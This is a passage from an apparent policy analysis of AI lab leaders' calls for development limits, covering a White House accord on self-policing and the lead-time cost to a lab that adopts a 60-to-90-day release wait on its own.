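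The calls are better evidence that the leaders feel trapped in the race. People who expected to gain from racing, even if everyone else raced, would have little reason to ask for a limit. This suggests that the leaders might accept a law that binds all the developers. The calls are weaker grounds for expecting an unsupervised body to work, because it would depend on each member's willingness to follow its rules, and the signatories say that no company can easily slow down alone.

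The White House accord that six companies signed on September 29, after Amodei's first call, also did not limit how fast they develop AI. The president praised their "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". In Gan's model, the accord's audits could make development somewhat safer, but each lab would still gain as much as before by speeding up.

Amodei's proposed wait would be a more demanding test. A leader that waited 60 to 90 days alone could lose between a third and all of its three-to-six-month lead over the best open-weight models. That is far more than OpenAI risked by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra for a few weeks. A company that adopted the wait alone would give much stronger evidence of restraint than any statement signed so far, but if none does so before a law requires it, that will not prove that the calls were insincere.
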